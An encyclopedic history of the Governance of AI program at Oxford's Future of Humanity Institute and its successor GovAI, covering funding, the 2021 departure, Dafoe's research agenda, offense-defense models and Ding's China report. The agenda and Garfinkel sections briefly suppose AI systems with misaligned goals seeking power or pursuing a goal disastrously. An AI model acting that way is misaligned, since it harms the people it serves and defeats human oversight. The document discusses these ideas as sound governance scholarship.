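# The Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the origins of GovAI

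## How the group formed at Oxford and why it left

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its researchers study what governments and companies should do about advanced artificial intelligence. Their field, AI governance, covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of these. GovAI grew out of a small group that the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at Yale University in 2016 and then built up at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The group left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit.

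FHI was older than the governance program and had much wider interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with three years of funding, to work on very large questions about humanity's future, including what might end it. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom recalls looking for people willing to work where no clear method existed yet, and there were few of them. In the institute's closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of those first hires, counts only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years. AI became a main topic almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about machines far more capable than people.

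At first most of FHI's AI work was technical. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* lists "AI safety", meaning computer science techniques for building safer systems, separately from "AI strategy", meaning the study of how geopolitics and governance structures will affect the development of advanced AI. AI strategy was an early name for AI governance. According to Sandberg, the case for a separate field was that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers and governments to adopt it is a different problem. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a machine learning workshop, Dafoe described the task as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that would best ensure that advanced AI is beneficial.

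Much of the group's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Oxford was one of the movement's centers, and FHI helped develop its ideas. Many effective altruists came to believe that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of a career or a donation. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which shared that view, became the main funder of both FHI and GovAI.

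### Dafoe's route from great-power peace to AI

Dafoe described how he got into the field on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that came out of effective altruism. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is the full transcript. His account starts with a chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The chart extended the growth of computing power far into the future and marked the points at which machines would match a dragonfly, a human and finally all humans together. Dafoe thought the comparison with brains was "hugely problematic" and Kurzweil's picture of the social consequences too rosy. But he came away believing that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years.

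Dafoe looked for a discipline that would let him study this. A doctoral program in science and technology studies at Cornell sounded broad enough, but the department mostly studied how societies construct their technologies. He wrote a master's thesis there on technological determinism, roughly the opposite idea. One of his cases was Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers tried to keep the outside world away until Commodore Perry arrived with American warships. He concluded that military and economic competition limits how far any society can choose its own path, a concern that recurs in his later writing on AI.

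From there he moved into political science and became, in his word, "distracted" by the question of why great powers go to war. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale, where he studied the causes of peace among liberal states and how reputation and honor motivate war, and taught statistical methods to doctoral students. AI remained something he talked about at parties, and he would reassure friends that there was still time, since machines could not yet beat people at the board game Go.

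In 2016 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could beat professional Go players. Dafoe had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure, but now decided not to wait and wrote to Bostrom. People often make such stories neater in hindsight, but the dates are consistent with this one. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016, by December Dafoe, still an assistant professor at Yale, had released a working paper on policy for superintelligent machines with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at the institute.

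### One group, three founding dates

Different accounts date GovAI to 2016, 2017 or 2018. A footnote in GovAI's 2021 departure announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, explains most of the difference. Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group started at Yale in 2016. The Governance of AI Program started at Oxford in 2017 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018.

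The move from Yale to Oxford was gradual. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 in two gifts for research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money covered two research assistants and Dafoe's move to Oxford, where he was to do part of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) over the following year. His workshop slides list both affiliations. Around the end of 2017 FHI was already calling him co-director of the Governance of AI Program, and Timelines Wiki, a secondary chronology, dates the program's launch to the last three months of that year.

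The date of the second name change is also unclear. The podcast of May 2018 introduces Dafoe as director of the "Center for the Governance of AI". Three months later, *Governing AI* (2018), a profile by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, still listed Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors of the "Governance of AI Program", though it already shortened this to GovAI. The profile also traces the program to an earlier FHI unit, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which it dates to 2015 and Sandberg dates to 2016. No new body was created in 2018. GovAI said in its annual report for that year that it chose the new name to signal its growth and its plans to grow further.

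GovAI gave 2018 as its founding year in the 2021 announcement, but on its current website it traces its founding to Yale in 2016. Either date is defensible, since the work began in 2016 and the Oxford center was founded in 2018. Some people from the Yale period are still at GovAI, most notably Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group who now runs the organization.

### Staff and money

GovAI was very small for an organization that people often credit with shaping a field. It had 5 full-time researchers in 2018. It reported a core team of 7 and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators in 2019, and 9 and 21 in 2020. Dafoe's "almost a dozen" on the podcast presumably includes people who were not full-time researchers. Much of the work therefore came from people whose main job was elsewhere. Academic publications grew faster than the staff, from nine in 2019 to fifteen in 2020,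 alongside two major reports.

In 2018 the group hired Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who shared one and a half posts as project managers. Anderljung also became the contact for people who wanted to join. Garfinkel, who had been writing papers with Dafoe, became a doctoral scholar with the group in 2019.

Recruitment was informal at first. When Wiblin asked how newcomers could get into the field, Dafoe suggested, among other things, emailing someone, perhaps Flynn. The following year the group opened its first fellowship, for people who wanted to try the work over a summer. More than 250 applied and 5 got in. Plenty of people were willing to try, but there were too few places and supervisors, which fits Dafoe's complaint on the podcast that the field had no proper career pipeline.

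Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million to FHI as a whole, which worked on biological risks, technical AI safety and much else besides AI governance. GovAI's 2018 annual report mentions this grant and the group's own funding in the same sentence, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse. The grant was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. According to Sandberg, much of it stayed unspent because the Faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire people and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

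The grants for Dafoe's own group were far smaller:

- Open Philanthropy's $299,320 to Yale in 2017.
- A later gift of £323,646, then worth about $430,000, which Open Philanthropy made to Oxford for Dafoe's research at FHI.
- $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The grant page, the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), still places Dafoe at Yale and lists four lines of work: Chinese AI research and policy, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify international agreements, and the strategic properties of AI systems.
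- $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, for work with the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who led the group's surveys.
- $450,000 in 2020 from Open Philanthropy, through another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc as visitors.

These five add up to about $1.7 million. The Oxford years cost more than that, since FHI provided offices and administrative staff, and GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council for support without saying how much they gave.

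### The departure in 2021

GovAI's break with Oxford began in 2021, when DeepMind, the Google-affiliated company whose Go program had drawn Dafoe into the field, offered him a senior role. DeepMind was by then owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Dafoe wanted to keep leading GovAI as well, but the university answered that he could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research center depended on his holding one at Oxford.

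GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit, an option its leaders had considered before. They expected much less administrative work outside the university and more freedom to take on new activities. They also pointed out that most of the group's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so an Oxford center no longer matched the community around it.

GovAI relaunched later in 2021. Because a new charity takes time to set up, the Centre for Effective Altruism, an established nonprofit in the movement, acted as fiscal sponsor, providing a legal and financial home until GovAI had its own. GovAI reported raising $3.8 million for the coming years, more than twice the total of the five earlier grants. About two thirds of the $3.8 million probably came from a two-year Open Philanthropy grant of $2,537,600, paid through the same sponsor.

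According to the first announcement, Dafoe would stay on as co-leader, but by the relaunch he was president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel was acting director. Anderljung became head of policy. The break from FHI was otherwise slight. GovAI said that its staff worked in the same Oxford building as FHI, and that Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of FHI's AI governance team.

Sandberg explains the departure differently. He writes in his history that the group, by then FHI's largest team, left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the Philosophy Faculty, and he does not mention DeepMind. The two accounts are compatible. From 2020 the Faculty had stopped FHI from raising money and hiring, and Garfinkel listed hiring and fundraising first among the things GovAI had gained by leaving. The DeepMind offer probably forced a decision, and the Faculty's restrictions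 made it an easy one. If GovAI had been content at Oxford, it could have looked for another director with an Oxford post. But both accounts may be slanted, because GovAI had reason to be diplomatic in public about a university it was still leaving, and Sandberg had watched his institute close. Neither account includes the Faculty's version.

### The objection about DeepMind

The announcement drew an immediate challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A member who posts as ofer asked whether GovAI would continue to study the regulation of AI companies. An Alphabet employee was about to help lead GovAI, which advised on rules that could affect Alphabet's share price. To ofer, this looked like a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did "(or avoids doing)" on the subject. The comment originally also said that Alphabet has a duty to maximize its share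 price, but ofer later withdrew that claim as probably wrong and said the main point did not depend on it.

A GovAI staff member agreed that the issue was important. They said that the group would continue to research regulation, and that most of its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. This answers only half of the objection, because a conflict of interest can also lead a group to avoid certain questions, and that bias is hard to detect from a list of publications.

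The practical safeguards were more convincing. GovAI planned a board on which none of industry, policy or academia would hold a majority, and people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision concerned. The staff member's example of such a decision was ranking AI companies by how responsible they were. After the relaunch, GovAI added that it did not currently accept funding from private companies. Ofer wanted a promise about the future too, since even the hope of a later donation can influence what an organization publishes. Ofer also asked about an unfamiliar donor thanked in GovAI's report for 2021. GovAI removed the name at the donor's request and said only that the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry.

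It is hard to tell whether these rules still apply. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* page was still online in May 2026, but its text is years out of date. It describes GovAI as a sponsored project awaiting independence and Dafoe as chair of its advisory board. Under the policy on that page, staff and affiliates must withdraw from decisions where they have a moderate or strong conflict, and in strong cases they must not offer an opinion either. The page also rules out donations from for-profit organizations, but still with the word "currently", so ofer never got the promise.

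GovAI appears to have followed its rules and, on the original complaint, gone further than they require. Its *Team* page of November 2026 lists Dafoe only as an affiliate. The board consists of two academics, the interim head of a policy research center and a technology entrepreneur, so no one sector has a majority. All the institutional funders named in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) are philanthropic. Its ties to industry now come through people and advice. Four of its affiliates work at Google DeepMind, and its researchers give AI companies feedback on their safety policies. Some of its fellows go on to jobs at those companies, and a ban on corporate donations does not address the influence of a prospective employer.

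### After Oxford

FHI did not last long after its largest team left. The hiring and fundraising freeze continued, and researchers who left were not replaced. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg writes more bluntly of "gradual suffocation". He recalls a joke unit of bureaucracy, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. These accounts come from only one side, but the unspent millions from Open Philanthropy suggest that the institute did not close for lack of money.

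The early members of the governance group went on to successful careers. Dafoe is now senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Leung went to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister on AI. Zhang teaches political science at Syracuse University. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the group's 2018 report on China's AI plans, teaches at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Toby Shevlane, who studied when researchers should publish AI findings, runs an AI forecasting company.

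GovAI has grown well beyond its size at Oxford. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to it between 2020 and February 2025, worth about $13 million in total. In April 2025 the UK office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London. GovAI spent $11.9 million that year, almost double its 2024 spending, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Its three-month fellowship received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 74 or 81 people (the annual report gives both numbers), fewer than one in 200 applicants. By November 2026 the team page listed about 60 staff. Garfinkel is executive director and John Halstead is director of research. Anderljung, who had led policy and research until recently, is principal researcher.

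## The 2018 research agenda and the group's theoretical work

Dafoe drafted a research agenda for the new field in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, 2018) is mostly a long list of questions, preceded by an argument for working on them. As in his workshop slides, Dafoe defines the governance problem as devising the right global norms, policies and institutions. He again distinguishes it from AI safety, because a company may know how to make its system safer and still lack the time, money or motive to do it.

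Dafoe describes a hypothetical AI lab whose researchers come to believe, a year after he is writing, that a major effort would give them superhuman capabilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months, possibly including hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capabilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe sees AI governance as the problem of preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

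He lists four possible sources of catastrophe:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to a few leaders and keep it there.
- Great-power war. AI could reward whoever strikes first, or speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it.
- Misaligned AI. People could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values. Dafoe thinks this is much more likely if labs or countries are racing, because safety work takes time.
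- Value erosion through competition. Everyone has to choose, again and again, between what they care about and what keeps them competitive, and those who choose the former lose wealth and power.

Dafoe treats all four as negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on people other than those responsible. Competition does not necessarily make cars less safe, because buyers will pay to protect themselves. But a company that releases a dangerous AI system keeps any profits, while most of the people the system harms may live in other countries or not be born yet. The company will therefore take bigger risks than everyone else would want, even if nobody there is careless or malicious. Governments often deal with externalities through regulation or liability, but no government has authority over all the countries and generations that AI could affect.

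Dafoe concludes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks. "Sufficient" seems too strong. If nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, good institutions can stop people from building one, but they would have to keep doing so until someone solves the technical problem.

### Transformative AI and the three clusters

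Dafoe defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", a deliberate compromise between a stricter and a looser definition. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had required a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, while other people applied "transformative" to any technology that reorganizes an industry. Dafoe worried that the strict definition would cut researchers off from the wider discussion of AI and lead them to overlook small beginnings, since the first steam engines did not look revolutionary to most people. With the loose definition, they might lose sight of the largest effects. But his compromise sets no threshold for "radical", so two people can agree on everything AI has done so far and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

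The questions fall into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparison with building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI can do, what it will be able to do and when, and how hard it is to make safe, just as the city's planners need to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers everything from unemployment to an arms race between great powers. Dafoe compares it to dealing with developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can end up harming each other. Ideal governance is the master plan, or what people would build if they managed to cooperate.

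Dafoe thought a master plan could be useful early on, because powerful actors would cooperate more readily now if they could see a long-term arrangement that suited them. The Windfall Clause follows this logic. In the version Dafoe presented in a later set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, companies would commit in advance to share any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The commitment costs a company almost nothing when it signs, because it will probably never earn that much. The slides also include a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into actions people can take soon.

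Dafoe also wanted to know whether AI could help rivals cooperate, for example by mediating disputes or monitoring agreements. This question is now part of a research area called Cooperative AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Dafoe was a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

The technical cluster starts with the question of whether AI could improve suddenly at many things at once. If it could, there would be little point in working out which capabilities will arrive before others. One possible cause is a bottleneck, where the scarcest input limits progress. In a footnote, Dafoe models this as f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), where the inputs might be computing power, data and algorithms. If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, progress is 0, and adding more Y or Z does nothing. When X reaches 1, progress rises to 1 as well.

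The effect is bigger when the other inputs have already accumulated, which Dafoe calls an overhang. With X = 1 and both Y and Z at 10, progress is 1. If a breakthrough raises X to 10, progress rises tenfold, although Y and Z have not changed. Someone watching only Y and Z would see years of investment with no result and then a leap. But the function does not explain why X should rise quickly. If X takes a decade to rise from 1 to 10, so does progress. Dafoe acknowledges the skeptics' evidence that technology usually advances gradually and unevenly.

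### Extreme risks, present harms and the unranked list

Dafoe says in the preface that he concentrates on extreme risks. He gives three reasons for studying risks more than opportunities: anticipating them is often more urgent, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind losses more than they value gains. He says he chose extreme risks over moderate ones because he was writing for people who already prioritized extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He describes these readers accurately but doesn't give anyone else a reason to share their priority.

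Dafoe adds that he does not mean to imply that extreme outcomes are probable, or even the most important. He had already listed a similar inference as a "common misunderstanding" in his workshop slides. But he encourages the misunderstanding himself in the agenda's abstract by writing that AI's consequences could plausibly "dwarf other global concerns".

Critics of this focus think it takes attention away from people AI is already harming, for instance through biased algorithms or the loss of privacy. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who called worries about advanced AI "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". It also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

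Dafoe argued that extreme risks do not require future technology. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he imagined that AI research stopped in 2018 and people only added more data, sensors and computers. He thought this could still lead to mass unemployment, monopolies that nobody can challenge, and governments that no longer need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. It might also reveal the location of the submarines that countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He also argued that a very large risk from more advanced AI should receive some research if nobody can confidently rule it out.

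Prunkl, who worked at FHI, and Whittlestone, who worked at Cambridge, think the division into near-term and long-term issues is misleading because it mixes up four separate choices. Researchers can study current or much more advanced AI, and immediate or distant effects. They can prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones, and study harms of every size or only the largest. A biased algorithm is current technology, but if it entrenches inequality, the effects could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone place GovAI among the groups that study mostly the long-term effects of AI at every level of capability.

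They also show how the labels can lead people to misread each other's arguments. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon.

This is a good reason to drop the labels, but it answers only part of the objection. Money and researchers are limited, so a group that focuses on the largest possible harms will do less for people facing smaller, more certain ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that more extreme harms tend to be less certain. They praise Dafoe for stating his focus openly but wish he had explained it more. In a later handbook chapter, *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, Dafoe cites them and calls for "scalable governance", meaning work on pressing problems that will also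 help with extreme ones. He also widens the first of his four risks from totalitarianism to "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", which is closer to his critics' concerns.

The agenda is also unusual in not ranking its questions. Dafoe gives criteria for choosing among them (importance, tractability, neglect, and the researcher's own skills and interests), but his simplest advice is to begin with whatever question "most grab[s] you". He thought the field was too uncertain about its core problems for everyone to work on the same one, and that people do better work on subjects they know. This advice is sensible for a new researcher but less useful to a funder choosing between two projects. An unranked list is also hard to prove wrong.

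Dafoe defended this breadth more fully in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020). He described three views of advanced AI: as one or a few superintelligent agents, as a varied "ecology" of systems, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. On the first view, the field should concentrate on the few labs most likely to build such an agent. On the other two, danger could arise in many areas, including nuclear strategy, labor markets and surveillance, and the field needs experts in all of them. Since Dafoe did not know which view was right, he wanted the field to have a diverse portfolio. He compared the community he hoped for to a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

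Dafoe's example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no one could have planned for, such as Soviet espionage and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe expected any detailed plan for international control of AI written years ahead to fail too. He thought it would help instead to have knowledgeable people whom decision-makers already trusted. He therefore guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written results, such as training, reputation and contacts.

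This theory is also convenient for someone who runs a research group, because it makes weak publications matter less and is very hard to test. Dafoe partly guards against this by saying that producing good research may still be the best way to build the field.

### Attackers, defenders and scale

The group's theoretical papers took up particular questions from the agenda, such as whether new technology would favor attackers or defenders. Scholars of war call this the offense-defense balance and have often described it as a fixed ratio. On this view, if it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, it should take $6 million to beat $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

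Their clearest model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D, and each unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

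| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. Later the defender has found most of the flaws, and the attacker rarely finds one the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

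The turning point comes when the defender can find half the flaws, which may be a long way off for large systems. With 1,000 flaws, raising the effort on both sides from 10 to 100 increases the expected zero-days from 9.9 to 90. This fits an earlier argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws because attackers seldom find the same ones. In the model, his argument holds only at low levels of effort.

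For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions do not remove the basic pattern. If both sides use similar tools and so find similar flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. New flaws are a bigger problem for the defender. If the number of flaws doubles along with both sides' effort, the number of zero-days doubles too, and the turning point gets no closer. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although many users are slow to install updates.

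When the paper came out, human testers still found flaws that automated tools missed. As of 2026, the leading AI models can find and exploit flaws in real software, so the effective effort on both sides has grown a great deal. It is unclear which side gains, because nobody knows what share of the flaws in important software defenders have already found. But in the paper's model, giving defenders a new tool first reduces the expected number of zero-days. If both sides start with an effective effort of 5 and only the defender moves up to 8, that number falls from 2.5 to 1.

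The same pattern appears in a model of a ground invasion. The defender has to spread its army along ten points of a border, while the attacker can mass its troops at a few of them but needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. One unit is the largest number of troops that can usefully fit at one point. With one unit on each side, 0.8 of a unit gets through. This rises to 1.2 with two units each and falls to zero with five, when the defender is strong enough everywhere. In missile defense, by contrast, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would probably get in each other's way before the defender had enough to fill the sky. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, then on average 2 missiles get through when 10 face 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100.

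Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid drawing conclusions about what their analysis means for peace, since scholars disagree about whether easier attacks make war more likely. Dafoe later returned to the question with Bressler and Trager. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense is easy, and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires expensive armies. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. If the model is right, a gradual shift toward offense could do the most damage partway through. Members of the Oxford group also applied offense-defense reasoning to the question of when to publish AI research.

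### Structural risk

People often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out structural risk, which arises when technology changes the incentives people face. Their historical example is the European railroads before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. According to one well-known interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war.

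AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI let a country track its enemy's hidden missiles, the enemy might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

Incentives also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

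Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest a rough test. If the risk would stay about the same had one person behaved differently, the cause is probably structural, and training or punishing individuals will not help much. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. The Uber case fits this test poorly, since one stubborn engineer might have kept the brake enabled. Most real disasters involve a mix of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, and sorting them into three categories can become an argument about words. The idea is more useful as a reminder to look at incentives as well as individuals. It also gave political scientists and historians an obvious role in a field that had mostly turned to engineers, ethicists and experts on dual-use technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, asked for more people from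 both disciplines.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments

Some of the sharpest criticism of the case for working on AI risk came from inside the group. Garfinkel set it out in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), and at much greater length in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he mentioned that he had recorded the interview about a year before its release.

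Garfinkel starts with the simple argument that AI will change the world enormously, so people who care about the future should work on it. He accepts the premise but does not think the conclusion follows. The industrial revolution changed the world too, but it is hard to say what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make it turn out better for people today. The case for working on AI depends on whether someone can push events in a direction that is foreseeably good and will last.

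Garfinkel mainly criticized the classic argument for an AI catastrophe, especially as made in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In this argument, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal with disastrous results. The usual example is a machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Garfinkel thought the argument relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as intelligence and goals, and on toy thought experiments whose strength as evidence was unclear.

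He also found the story hard to reconcile with machine learning as he knew it. He saw little reason to expect such a huge jump by a single system. Developers usually shape a machine's behavior while it is learning, rather than building a capable machine and then typing in a goal. Machines already learn things that nobody can define precisely, such as how to recognize a face, so it was not obvious why human preferences should be uniquely difficult.

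Defenders of the classic arguments can reasonably reply that the thought experiments were meant to show that a very capable system need not have good goals, and that many different goals would give it a reason to seek power. Neither point depends on a sudden jump in capabilities or a literal paperclip factory. A system can also understand what people want without being motivated to do it, which limits the comparison with faces. On this view, people applied the old arguments too literally, but those arguments still work as part of a longer one that includes evidence about real systems. Defenders who argue this concede much of what Garfinkel wanted, since he was criticizing the published case and said his objections were not decisive. Dafoe's handbook chapter describes a similar change in AI safety, from thought experiments about superintelligence toward experiments on existing systems.

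Garfinkel did not conclude that people should leave the field. He thought the risk of AI destabilizing relations between great powers was plausible and badly under-researched, although he doubted that a medium-sized war would affect the very long run. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. He still considered a plausible and neglected cause better than most, since no other cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future either.

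He did want effective altruists to watch for "justification drift", where their interest in AI stays the same while their reasons for it keep changing. Dafoe's 2020 essay puts less weight on superintelligence than many earlier writers did, and more on ordinary economic and military change. Dafoe had already named war, surveillance and unemployment as dangers in 2018, so for him at least these reasons were not new, although the essay could look like an example of drift.

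## Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI plans and capabilities

In his research agenda, Dafoe warned that countries racing each other would neglect safety, but whether a race was under way depended largely on China. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's "primary" center of AI innovation by 2030, and press reports of an AI arms race multiplied that year. In March 2018 the Oxford group released *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), in which the graduate student Jeffrey Ding tried to assess China's AI plans and its existing capabilities.

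Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa at age three. In another 80,000 Hours interview, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he says he came to FHI by answering a call for interns that favored Mandarin speakers. His report draws on Chinese documents, some of which he translated, including parts of a 500-page book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-sponsored think tank. He compared the State Council's plan with China's earlier technology plans and with other countries' strategies, and collected figures on four "drivers" of AI: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector.

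The plan called for a core AI industry with an output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. A market research firm had put the industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target alone required tenfold growth in three years. Ding warns, however, that nobody had clearly distinguished "core" AI from everything related to it.

### Four beliefs about China

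Ding disputed four beliefs he considered common, including that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. A 2016 government plan had already listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued the 2017 plan. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan traced the government's urgency to March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They called the defeat a "Sputnik moment".

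Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Western observers thought they had to catch up with China's national strategy, while Chinese strategists thought they were behind because the Obama administration had published three AI papers in 2016. The plan still mattered, as Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, date the top leadership's close attention to AI to 2017.

Ding also used earlier technology plans to judge what this one might achieve. China made biotechnology a priority in the 1980s, supporting it with national laboratories and about 1.5 billion yuan from its main science program between 1986 and 2000. Decades later it had some notable successes, such as in cloning, but only 2.5% of the new drug molecules discovered from 2007 to 2015 came from China, compared with 56.3% from the United States.

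Ding also found rivalry between ministries, contrary to the belief that China's leaders simply issued orders and everyone else followed. The State Council's plan put the science ministry in charge of implementation and did not mention three other agencies that had shared the job under an earlier plan. One of them, the industry ministry, issued its own AI action plan that December. City governments and companies were also recruiting researchers and funding projects for their own reasons. But the government had ways to control the companies. More than 35 technology firms had set up Communist Party committees, and regulators were discussing 1% stakes that would give officials seats on company boards. Ding's evidence shows that these groups had different interests, but not how far they could resist the leadership on something it cared about.

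Ding also rejected the belief that people in China hardly discussed AI safety and ethics. The Tencent book examined the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference on beneficial AI, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch, a law school dean thought people should embrace AI rather than worry too much, while another legal scholar wanted to tackle its legal problems early.

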